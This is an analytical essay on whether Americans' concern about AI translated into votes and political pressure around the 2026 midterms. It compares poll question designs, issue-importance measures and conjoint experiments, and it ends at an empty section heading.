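# Whether concern about AI shows up in voting and political behavior

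## What it takes for an opinion about AI to become political pressure

A large share of Americans worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and majorities of both main parties' supporters want the government to regulate it more. How much those worries affect elections and lawmaking is a separate question. Most of the evidence on it comes from the United States between the 2024 presidential election and the November 2026 congressional elections.

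In December 2025, Navigator Research, a polling project with progressive advisers, surveyed 1,000 registered voters. Sixty percent wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society, including 63% of Democrats, 59% of Republicans, 52% of independents and a majority of the people who viewed AI favorably (Russell, Smith and Cousens, *Views of AI and data centers*, 2025). But when the same respondents chose the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on, only 7% chose AI, ranking it 18th of 22, while 57% chose inflation (Navigator Research, *2025 Wrapped*, 2025). In May 2026, Navigator asked 1,500 likely voters in closely fought congressional districts for the single most important issue, and 1% named AI (Navigator Research, *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026).

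These answers are consistent with each other. Agreeing with a pollster that AI needs more rules takes a few seconds and doesn't commit a person to anything. For the opinion to put pressure on a politician, a person has to sincerely hold it, care about it more than other issues, see a difference between the candidates on it, and act on it by voting, writing or signing something. Then a politician has to notice and expect political harm from ignoring it.

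### From holding an opinion to costing a politician something

Some survey answers barely reflect an opinion. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined the answers people gave when interviewers asked them the same policy questions more than once. Many changed their answers between interviews much as if they were answering at random. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate "do not have meaningful beliefs" even on questions that politicians have fought over for years.

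Views on data centers, the large computing facilities that AI runs on, were similarly unsettled in late 2025. Russell and colleagues found that most people had heard little or nothing about new ones, and that 36% would support one in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area by the summer of 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. Support for regulating AI barely changed over those months, with 68% telling Annenberg that the government had done too little. A steady total could reflect settled views, but random answers would also produce one because they cancel out across many respondents.

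A sincere opinion about AI still has to compete with everything else a voter cares about. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind when people think about politics. AI had almost none in December 2025, when Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked people to name the most important political issue in their own words and 0%, after rounding, named technology. *Issue importance* is how much an issue weighs in a person's choice between candidates. A voter who has just read a week of headlines about chatbots may think of AI first and still choose a senator based on health care. AI also competes with the economy, which 84% of registered voters called very important to their vote in the 2026 midterms, according to Hartig (2026) in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*.

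Most people pay little attention to most issues. The minority who care intensely about an issue and follow it form what Converse called an *issue public*. An issue public for AI would include a parent who tracks every state bill on chatbots for minors, but not a neighbor who tells a pollster that AI needs more rules and then forgets about it for a year. Converse argued that a controversy has political effects, such as changed votes and letters to the editor, only within its issue public. None of the eight issue publics he could trace included a clear majority of the electorate, and the smallest included less than 20%.

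Krosnick (1990), in *Government policy and citizen passion*, found that people who attach great personal importance to a policy think about it often, see rival candidates as further apart on it, and base their preferences between presidential candidates on it. Their views are also hard to change. Most Americans belong to very few issue publics, and their self-interest, social identities and values determine which ones. Some of the causation may run the other way, since someone who already likes a candidate can come to regard that candidate's best issue as the most important one. If Converse and Krosnick are right, the size of AI's issue public matters far more than the share of people who want more regulation (60%).

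There is some dispute about how much voters take their opinions from politicians. Zaller had earlier explained many survey answers as echoes of what political leaders say, but later decided that this account gave such answers too much importance. It also left out issue publics, groups of voters with intense opinions on an issue that leaders cannot easily change. In Zaller's revised view, parties organize these groups to advance the parties' own policy goals, so an issue public that no party takes up may have little influence despite its strong opinions.

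A voter who cares about AI needs a candidate to vote for. If both candidates promise "guardrails", or neither mentions the subject, the voter's opinion on AI gives no reason to choose one over the other. In Navigator's December 2025 survey, only 7% thought AI was among the things Donald Trump and congressional Republicans were most focused on, and 6% thought so of congressional Democrats. Neither party had *issue ownership*, the advantage a party has when voters trust it more than its rival to handle an issue. On AI, 25% trusted Republicans more, 23% trusted Democrats more, and a majority trusted neither or did not know. Polls reported in September 2026 disagreed about which party led. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described a New York Times/Siena poll with a small Republican lead, and a week later Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors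 Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead.

Candidates can tell voters how they differ from their opponents on AI. In South Carolina's 2026 Senate race, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling the Republican incumbent, Senator Graham, "Data Center Darline". Andrews won. But the data center was one of several charges in the advertisements, which also presented Graham as neglecting living costs and being a puppet of the president, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026).

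Acting on an opinion about AI takes effort and an opportunity. Writing to a legislator takes time, and a voter in a district with no real contest can do little with a ballot. Data-center opponents had an advantage that other people worried about AI lacked. Nobody in the November 2026 election could vote directly on a national AI law, but some people could vote directly on data-center development. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that there were 41 local ballot contests on the issue, and the side against development won 40 of them. Voters in these contests did not have to rank data centers against inflation or find a candidate who agreed with them. This helps explain how the same election could produce those results and a post-election poll in which AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to its Republican pollster,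 Brent Buchanan.

Finally, the politician has to expect that ignoring the opinion will hurt them politically. An incumbent may blame a lost vote on prices, count on voters forgetting by the next election, or fear the other side's donors more. But a nervous legislator may also act before any voter has switched. Buchanan's respondents, asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A legislator could take that as a warning even though AI had decided hardly any votes.

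A hypothetical House race shows how majority support for AI regulation can change few votes. Of 300,000 voters, 60%, or 180,000, want more regulation. Only 1% of all voters, or 3,000 people, consider AI the most important issue, and all of them want more regulation. Half of these 3,000 see a difference between the candidates. Of those 1,500, four in five would have voted for the candidate more favorable to regulation anyway, out of party loyalty, so 300 people switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 600 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

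Only the 60% and the 1% come from polls. The 1% is probably too strict a measure, because an issue in second or third place can still decide a wavering voter's choice. Even so, the example suggests why a majority this large can fail to sway a safe incumbent. It also suggests that a small group could matter in close races and in contests where few people vote.

### The American rules that matter here

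Many of those low-turnout contests are *primaries*, where voters choose a party's candidate for the general election. Where one party dominates a district, its primary effectively decides the election. A few thousand determined people have more influence there than in November.

The *midterms* are the national elections halfway through a president's four-year term. All 435 House seats are up for election, along with about a third of the Senate and many governorships. The president is not on the ballot but usually dominates the campaign, which makes it harder to trace a result to any one policy. Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms.

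A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC that opposes AI regulation can put pressure on legislators who favor regulation by threatening to spend millions of dollars on ads against them. The ads need not mention AI. But Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs friendly to the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories.

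Several American states have regulated AI, while Congress has not settled on national rules. *Federal preemption* means a national law or order that stops states from enforcing their own rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, but lawsuits and lost funds can make the law expensive to keep. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* called the order a challenge to the will of voters in both Republican and Democratic states, and pointed out that Congress had rejected a ban on state AI rules almost unanimously. Trump signed the order eleven months before the midterms, so the White House either expected it to affect few votes or thought it was worth losing some.

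### Four different worries

"Concern about AI" covers several fears that have little in common, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Four of these fears come up most in American politics.

*Catastrophic-risk concern* is the worry that advanced AI could cause mass death or escape human control. In a national poll from April 2025, 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by the poll's researchers in the Cobb County Courier. Shortly before the 2026 midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The second figure is a less precise measure of catastrophic-risk concern, since someone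 might oppose such systems because they worry about their job.

Worries about jobs and children are at least as common. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,800 registered voters, found that 69% expected AI to eliminate or reduce job opportunities and 63% expected it to expose young people to harmful content online. *Data-center opposition* is objection to building AI's computing facilities, whether anywhere in the country or near one's own home. People have other worries too. Privacy got the worst rating of the 13 areas in the Annenberg survey, where 69% expected AI to do harm in that area and 6% expected it to do good.

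A politician can satisfy one of these groups without doing anything for the others. Age limits on chatbots, for example, do not save a paralegal's job or make a powerful AI system safer. Some fears also feel more immediate than others. Third Way's *Proceed with Caution* found that voters worried most about threats to their families, finances and personal information, and less about abstract matters such as the pace of AI development.

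People's reasons for opposing data centers are mostly local and practical, so a vote against one is not by itself a vote about catastrophic risk. Higher utility bills were the leading worry across party lines in Navigator's December 2025 survey. *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (Boudreau, 2026) found that people in contested districts blamed heavy users of electricity, including data centers, as well as the utility companies. Concern about AI's effect on the environment also grew over the year to September 2026, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

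The Annenberg figures more clearly separate opposition to local data centers from pessimism about AI. Opposition rose 12 points in about four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its national impact to be negative, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. Yet the two groups opposed a nearby data center at similar rates, 64% and 60%. If a general dread of AI were behind the opposition, the heaviest users should have been much less opposed.

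The opponents' demands are different too. Navigator's respondents heard an argument for building more data centers and then two possible replies. The reply that accepted construction but called for protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their fair share scored a net +44, while the one that called for slowing or stopping construction scored +4. Opinion has hardened since December 2025, and some opponents would now refuse any terms. But a county that rejects a data center sets no rules for the AI systems that would have run in it, and the developer can try another county.

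Some people surely vote against data centers because they fear what advanced AI might do, but ballots don't record voters' reasons. Converse raised the same difficulty about the 1850s. Antislavery societies had enrolled perhaps 3 to 4% of adults outside the South, and the new Republican Party, founded on opposition to slavery, soon took 46% of the presidential vote there. Converse suspected that many of those voters cared more about free land in the West, railroad charges or immigrants competing for jobs. This remains a conjecture because there were no opinion surveys at the time. Whatever their reasons, the party they voted for ended slavery within a decade.

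## How important voters say AI is

In recent polls, the share of Americans who call AI important to an election ranges from 1% to 81%, mostly because the questions differ. Some pollsters made people pick a single issue, while others let them call as many issues important as they liked.

### What each kind of question picks up

Gallup (2026) asks an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The interviewer never mentions AI, so the answers measure whether it is already on people's minds (its salience) and miss worries that surface only when somebody asks about them. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a table of monthly results, the category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology", which drew 1% or less in every month from April to October 2026. Gallup's staff also sort the answers into categories, and a reply such as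 "AI is taking our jobs" could go under technology or unemployment.

More people mention small issues when they can give several answers. AP-NORC (2025), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, let people list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Immigration came first with 44% and taxes came tenth with 13%. AI was not in the top ten, so at most 13% named it.

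A list of issues reminds people only of the issues on it. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked 1,061 likely voters in February which of eight issues would matter most to their vote, and AI was not one of the eight. The early waves of Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) also left AI off the list. Navigator added it in May 2026, when 1% picked it.

The wording of the option matters too. In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3% chose "AI data centers" as the most important issue facing the country, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. A parent worried about chatbots might have passed over that option, and someone else might have picked it because no other option was closer to AI.

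Asking for a second choice picks up issues that people worry about but don't rank first. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), likely voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from 16 options. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, for a total of 4%. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% and the second choice of 17%. Echelon asked these questions near the start, before any about AI or data centers, and shuffled the options, so neither the earlier questions nor AI's place on the list could have given it an advantage.

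Long rankings are harder to interpret because an issue's place depends on how the pollster divides up the list. If the pollster splits "economy" into gas prices, housing and child care, AI may move ahead of some of them. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm of the Democratic strategist David Shor, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The slide doesn't give the percentage behind the rank, the question or the sample. The next slide, on optimism about AI, uses a January 2026 survey of 8,559 people, but it is unclear whether the ranking comes from the same survey.

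Rating questions produce the highest numbers because the pollster asks about one issue at a time, and a person can call every one very important. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026) found that 62% of registered voters called education very important to their vote. In Echelon's June survey, only 2% made education their first or second choice. The difference between these two polls isn't evidence that voters had started to care more about education, and a similar jump in AI's figures needs the same caution.

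AI scores much higher on this kind of question, though it still trails the leading issues. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 35% of adults called it one of the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The share was 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. These five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent gave that label to more than three of the five issues.

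The same AP-NORC poll asked what the next Congress should do. About 4 in 10 registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*). That is half the share who gave high priority to lowering the cost of living, but roughly equal to the share who wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration. This is the best pre-election evidence that AI regulation was among voters' second-tier priorities.

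Gallup's October ratings covered data centers instead of AI in general. The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). EconoTimes reported that 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for Iran. A rating doesn't show whether a person supports or opposes construction, so the 30% may include some people who want more data centers built.

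The 81% comes from the Rainey Center, a policy organization. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that this share of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question is very easy to agree with. It combines AI rules with protecting jobs, which plenty of people would want even if AI did not exist. It also asks only whether a candidate should have a plan, and few people would oppose that on any subject. The 81% includes both "essential" and "important" answers, and it concerns an election two years after the midterms. A voter could sincerely give this answer and never consider AI when choosing a member of Congress.

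| Poll | Sponsor | Date and sample | Question | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup | Gallup | Monthly, April–October 2026 | Most important problem, in people's own words | 1% or less (technology) |
| Navigator Research | Navigator Research | May 5–14, 2026; 1,500 likely voters in contested districts | Top priority for Congress, one choice | 1% |
| Echelon Insights | Echelon Insights, with some questions for Puck | June 11–14, 2026; 1,012 likely voters | Biggest and second-biggest issue, 16 options | 1% first, 4% first or second |
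| NBC News, reported by Reason | NBC News | October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centers) |
| Blue Rose Research | Blue Rose Research | Not stated for the ranking | Ranking of 39 issues | 29th |
| AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes | Associated Press and NORC | October 8–12, 2026; 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues in the vote, several allowed | 35% |
| Gallup, reported by EconoTimes | Gallup | October 1–19, 2026; registered voters | Importance to the vote for Congress | 30% "extremely important" (data-center construction) |
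| Rainey Center, reported by Harbath | Rainey Center | Not stated | Importance of 2028 candidates having a plan on AI and jobs | 81% "essential" or "important" |

These sponsors have different interests. Blue Rose, for instance, tests which videos raise support for Democrats. The Associated Press and NORC pay for their own polls, according to the AP-NORC (2026) questionnaire, and Pew's main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. But every sponsor that made voters choose a single issue found that 3% or less chose AI, so the sponsors' politics are unlikely to explain the result.

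The questions also ask about different things. Gallup and Echelon ask about the country's problems, and Navigator asks about priorities for Congress. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked which one issue voters most wanted their local candidates to talk about. None of these is quite the same as issue importance. A voter might consider inflation the country's worst problem but see no difference between two candidates on it, and choose between them because of AI. So a low score on "biggest problem" doesn't prove that AI has no effect on votes. A high rating is even weaker evidence that it does, since people can't easily tell which issues drove their choice.

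### Whether AI rose, or only its rank

Gallup has the longest run of monthly figures on one question, and it shows no rise between April and October 2026. On Echelon's question, AI was the first choice of 1% in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which Echelon conducted for the news outlet Puck, 1% in June and 2% in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026). First and second choices together came to 3%, 4% and 4%. Comparisons with earlier waves are less reliable because the list of issues changed. Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) offered 15 issues instead of 16.

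Surveys of this size can't reliably detect such small changes, so the share of voters choosing AI could have doubled between spring and summer without these polls showing it. In a sample of 1,000, going from 1% to 2% means that 20 people choose AI instead of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, a pollster would need about 2,300 people in each survey, and more once the sample is weighted to resemble the electorate.

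A small change in responses can move an issue a long way in the rankings. In June, AI was one of seven issues tied at 1%, the lowest score on Echelon's list. In July it rose to 2%, a change that might have come from ten people. That tied it with climate change and put it ahead of six other issues, including abortion, gun rights and taxes.

Blue Rose found that AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, but it does not say how much AI gained. An issue that starts near the bottom can gain the most and still matter to few people. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI had passed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion in the ranking. Echelon's June figures partly match this. Counting first and second choices, AI was at 4%, ahead of guns and abortion (2% each) but behind climate change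 (6%).

The October NBC poll may also reflect a real increase. Reason argued that the 3% who named data centers as their top issue was a lot higher than in 2024, when no one would have done so. The magazine gave no 2024 figure, but the claim is plausible because local opposition grew quickly during 2026. The poll result is only about data centers, though, so it is little evidence of other worries over AI.

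AI's importance to voters probably did rise in absolute terms between 2024 and autumn 2026, from close to nothing to a few percent on questions that force a choice. Its rise in rank makes the change look bigger than it was. In spring 2026, few people whose job is to watch voters expected AI to be a top issue in November. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters, and 6% included AI or data centers, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

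### Whether AI hides inside other answers

A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may tell a pollster that the biggest issue is the cost of living, and the poll won't count that answer as concern about AI. If many voters answer this way, the 1% to 3% figures greatly understate how much AI matters to voters.

Blue Rose Research makes the broadest version of this argument. It says voters see AI and high prices as a single threat, in which an elite that already rigs the economy uses AI to rig it further. In its polling, 64% agreed in December 2025 that things in America are rigged for the elite, and 79% were concerned in March 2026 that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Reason magazine makes a narrower argument. Voters object to data centers mainly because they could raise electricity prices, so Reason counts anger at data centers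 as part of the anger about prices that dominated the NBC poll.

Blue Rose's figures show that many people worry about AI and many think the economy is rigged, but not that people who answer "cost of living" have AI in mind. They could just as well be thinking of rent or groceries. The same reasoning would also raise the count for almost any other issue. An analyst could attribute some cost-of-living answers to the Iran war, because of gas prices, and some answers about jobs to immigration. Anyone who reassigns some of these answers to AI has to do the same for other issues, and AI might then rank no higher.

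It is better to ask people what they meant, and Puck's July poll did that for one issue. Thirty percent of voters had named political corruption as the first or second biggest issue, and Echelon asked them to describe in their own words what kind they meant. The most common answer, at 39%, was corruption within the Trump administration. None of the published categories mentioned AI. The nearest one, the influence of wealthy elites and corporate interests, drew 9% of this group, or under 3% of all voters. Even if all of them were thinking of AI companies, which is very unlikely, AI's total would rise only from 4% to about 7%.

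In Gallup's monthly table, between 1% and 3% of respondents named unemployment or jobs as the country's most important problem from April to October 2026, so no more than 3% can have been thinking of AI when they gave that answer. Some who gave broader answers, such as "the economy", could also have been worried about AI and work, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

The cost-of-living category could contain the most hidden concern about AI because it is so large. In July, 45% of Echelon's respondents made it their first or second choice. If one in ten of them had data centers in mind, that would add 4.5 points and more than double AI's total. If only one in a hundred did, it would add less than half a point. Pollsters could measure the share with one follow-up question, like the one on corruption.

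Asking about AI by name carries the opposite risk of prompting concern. In March 2026, Blue Rose found that 52% of respondents were concerned about themselves or a family member losing a job in the next year. When the question specified a job loss because of AI, the figure was 56%. If people were reporting settled worries, the second figure should be no higher than the first, since anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job. The most likely explanation is that mentioning AI prompted some of the concern. The worry can still be sincere, but some people who express it may not have already been thinking about AI when they answered a question about the economy.

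Puck also found that 22% of voters had no opinion on Trump's handling of AI, compared with 3% for the economy. If voters saw AI as a central part of their economic troubles, more of them would presumably have had an opinion.

It is therefore reasonable to treat the single-issue figures as a minimum for data-center opposition and worries about jobs. Concern about electricity bills would add an unknown and possibly substantial amount. This argument applies much less to concern about catastrophic risk, because someone who fears that advanced AI will escape human control has no obvious reason to answer "cost of living", "jobs" or "corruption". A few might choose national security, which 4% of Echelon's respondents named as the biggest issue in June, but a war with Iran was under way at the time. The rest would have had to choose AI or "something else", and the 1% who chose AI in June also included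 anyone who chose it because of chatbots, lost jobs or a nearby data center.

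## Whether AI policy could change a vote

Someone who doesn't consider AI the country's biggest problem might still reject a candidate over it. Pollsters look for these voters using *vote-switching questions*, which ask whether a candidate's position on an issue would change the respondent's vote. The answers suggest that AI could swing elections by enormous margins, but they are a less reliable guide than experiments in which people choose between full candidate profiles. Researchers have hardly begun to run such experiments on AI.

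### Why vote-switching questions overstate the effect

In January 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* gave 1,021 voters a choice between two candidates for office in their district. One "supports regulating AI because the risks it poses are so large", and the other wants the government to take a hands-off approach because of AI's potential economic benefits. The first won 76% to 24%, with the support of 71% of Republicans.

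The pollsters learned almost nothing about votes by asking about candidates instead of policies. Neither candidate had a party, a record or a position on any other issue, so respondents could only choose between two AI policies. Their answers were almost identical to those they gave to a plain policy question in the same survey, where 77% of respondents and 75% of Republicans said the government should do more to regulate AI.

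The institute also showed people anonymous quotations from politicians and asked whether each one made them "more or less likely to support the candidate". Senator Ted Cruz's remarks, which dismissed concerns about AI, did worst. But Texans see Cruz's name and party on the ballot, and a Republican who dislikes the quotation may still prefer Cruz to any Democrat.

Daniel Colson founded the institute to promote oversight that would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and its staff use polls to press lawmakers to act. But the question about the two candidates mentioned only "risks", so people worried about lost jobs, or about children using chatbots, would have picked the same candidate as people who feared losing control of advanced AI.

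Some later polls seem relevant to elections but included no questions about voting. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) found that 81% of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails on AI in January 2026, while 8% preferred no regulation. Respondents to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also chose between policies. These polls are useful measures of opinion, but a person's policy preference doesn't show that the policy would change their vote, even in a swing district.

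"More or less likely" questions can also overstate how many votes a policy would change. Suppose a loyal Democrat hears that the local Democratic candidate wants to make AI companies liable for harming children. She answers "more likely", though she already planned to vote for that candidate. Her Republican neighbor gives the same answer and then votes Republican as usual. The poll counts both answers in the candidate's favor, though neither vote changed. Neither voter had to compare the candidate with an opponent or give up anything else they wanted, so it was easy to agree.

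Toscano and Stone (2026) asked a better version of this question in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly warned against federal preemption. The survey concentrated on five Republican-leaning states and Michigan, alongside a national sample. Respondents said whether one AI policy would make them more or less likely to vote for a 2026 candidate in their district. The survey randomly described the candidate as a Democrat or a Republican and randomly assigned the candidate one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants serving AI data centers.

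Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates among both Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning voters in the 17 states where Trump had done best, but it did not hurt Republicans elsewhere. Democratic-leaning voters strongly opposed candidates who wanted to speed up power-plant permits, while Republican-leaning voters nationally were close to neutral.

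Respondents were randomly assigned a position to read about, so the differences between positions are real effects on their answers. Toscano and Stone advise readers to take reports of vote-shifting "with a grain of salt". Yet they conclude that Trump voters in red states would switch their votes over AI, which their design can't show because respondents never saw an opponent. A Trump voter who becomes "less likely" to support a Republican may still be nearly certain to do so.

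The red-state finding also comes from a small part of the sample. Three positions, two candidate parties, two kinds of voter and three groups of states make 36 combinations, with about 170 people in each on average. In a group that small, the gap between "more likely" and "less likely" could easily be off by 12 points. The red-state groups were probably larger, given where the survey concentrated, but among 36 results a few large gaps will turn up by chance.

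### How a conjoint experiment works

A *conjoint experiment* puts the opponent, the party and the competing issues back into the choice. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, set out a widely used version of the method and tried it on invented presidential candidates. They listed eight attributes, including religion, profession, age and military service, each with two or six possible values. A computer drew a random value of every attribute for each of two candidates and displayed the pair side by side. Each of 311 respondents saw six pairs and had to choose one candidate from each.

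These attributes allow for 186,624 different candidates, and the experiment had room for only 3,732, too few to compare one particular candidate with another. The computer assigned the attributes at random, so candidates with military service resembled those without it in every other way, on average. If respondents chose the veterans more often than chance would explain, military service was the reason.

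The size of that difference is the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). For a candidate's AI policy, the formula would be:

AMCE = Σ p(c, r) × { E[Y(a₁, c, r)] − E[Y(a₀, c, r)] }

Here a₁ and a₀ are the two policies, such as regulation and a hands-off approach. The letter c stands for everything else about the candidate, and r for everything about the rival. Y is 1 if a voter chooses the candidate and 0 if not, so its average across voters, E[Y], is the share who choose the candidate. The weight p(c, r) is how often each combination of c and r occurs, and Σ means adding over all the combinations.

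To calculate the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of an AI policy by hand, one would hold the rival and the candidate's other attributes fixed and find how much the candidate's vote share rises when only the AI policy changes. One would then repeat this for every other combination of rival and attributes and average the results, giving more weight to more common combinations. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* shows that the AMCE is the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share.

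The weights can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that favoring regulation raises a candidate's share by 20 points against a rival from the same party and by 2 points against a rival from the other party. If the computer assigns parties by coin toss, half the pairs have two candidates from the same party, and the AMCE is 11 points. But the effect would be 20 points in a primary and only 2 points in nearly every general election, because those candidates come from different parties. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state and justify their weights.

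### Which issues have the power to move votes

An AMCE can be zero even on an issue that everyone cares about. If half of voters reject any candidate who supports the death penalty and the other half reject any candidate who opposes it, the two effects cancel out. To measure how important an issue is to voters, a researcher has to know each respondent's position and measure how much respondents penalize candidates who disagree with them.

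Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019), in *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, used the choices of 6,070 people in Britain to measure the importance of different issues. They avoided asking about importance directly because people can't easily tell which issues drove a choice. The same objection applies to asking people whether AI would change their vote.

Each respondent picked one of five positions on each of seven issues, drawn from a bank of 34. They then saw three pairs of candidates who took positions on three of those issues. The researchers scored each issue by estimating how heavily, on average, a voter would penalize a candidate who held the position of another voter chosen at random.

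The death penalty scored 0.85, about the same as Britain's relationship with the European Union at 0.84. Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and the main parties no longer mentioned it. An issue that politicians ignore can still have the power to change votes, so AI's absence from most campaigns does not prove that voters are indifferent to it.

Private involvement in the National Health Service (NHS) scored only 0.41 and ranked 23rd, even though respondents very heavily penalized candidates who wanted to privatize the service. Almost 80% of respondents wanted little or no private involvement and fewer than 5% wanted partial or full privatization, so there was little disagreement for the score to measure.

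Opinion on AI rules looks more like opinion on the NHS. In the toss-up districts, 81% wanted guardrails and 8% wanted no regulation. If we leave out the undecided and assume that each side would penalize the other as heavily as people do on some evenly split issue, AI would score about a third as high as that issue, because two random voters would seldom disagree about AI rules. A candidate who openly sided with the 8% could still lose a lot of votes, so candidates have good reason not to.

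American evidence suggests that party division also influences how much weight an issue carries with voters. *Do Polarized Issues Carry More Weight in Voter Decision-Making?* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) surveyed 2,109 registered voters just after the 2022 midterms. Respondents gave their views on 19 proposals, none of them about AI, and then chose one congressional candidate from each of six pairs. For each pair, they saw the candidates' positions on only two proposals. A proposal's importance was the share of people who chose a candidate they agreed with on it, minus the share who chose a candidate they disagreed with on it.

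That difference ranged from 14.1 percentage points for cutting the top income tax rate to 35.7 for replacing the Electoral College with a national popular vote. Proposals that divided Democrats from Republicans tended to matter more (a correlation of 0.58), while disagreement in the electorate as a whole had no clear relationship with importance. Alvarez and Morrier could not tell whether parties fight over issues voters already care about or voters come to care about issues because parties fight over them. Some respondents may also have used a candidate's positions to guess the missing party label.

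AI regulation barely divides the two parties' voters, so by this pattern it should affect votes less than abortion or immigration. One exception to the pattern is cutting Social Security benefits, which scored 30.9 points, the sixth highest of the 19 proposals, even though views on it were almost unrelated to party. Most voters agreed about it, and candidates who took the unpopular side lost support. A candidate who promised to leave AI companies alone might lose support in the same way, if voters heard about the promise.

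These scores are probably much higher than the effects in a real election. Alvarez and Morrier left out party labels because they feared the effect of party would dwarf that of policy.

### Experiments on AI itself

No published conjoint experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary candidates' AI policies along with their parties. The nearest studies each lack something.

Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, tested speeches by political candidates in ten countries. Each respondent read a promise to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some versions added populist rhetoric, either alone or with ethno-nationalist rhetoric. Respondents supported protecting workers less when the threat was technology than when it was offshoring or changing consumer demand. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues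 (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, take this to mean that technological change does not drive people toward candidates who promise to protect workers the way offshoring does.

That is discouraging for a candidate hoping to run on AI and jobs. But every version of the speech appealed to workers who felt vulnerable to technology, so the candidate might gain more as that group grows. The study concerns jobs and offers little evidence about the other worries.

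*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a full conjoint experiment on AI policy with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 points. Whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, each had about a quarter of that effect. Left–right ideology made no difference to these preferences.

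People were choosing between proposals, so nobody had to abandon a party to get the safer one, and the 12 points don't measure a gain in votes. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues also left out candidates in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, in which 6,000 Americans and Canadians weighed changes in jobs and prices caused by generative AI or offshoring.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would ask people for their own views on AI, then have them choose between pairs of candidates with party labels and positions on AI, prices and abortion. They would report the effect of AI policy separately for candidates from different parties and candidates from the same party. To learn about concern over catastrophic risk, they would also need to vary the stated purpose of the AI policy.

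### An invented example of net votes moved

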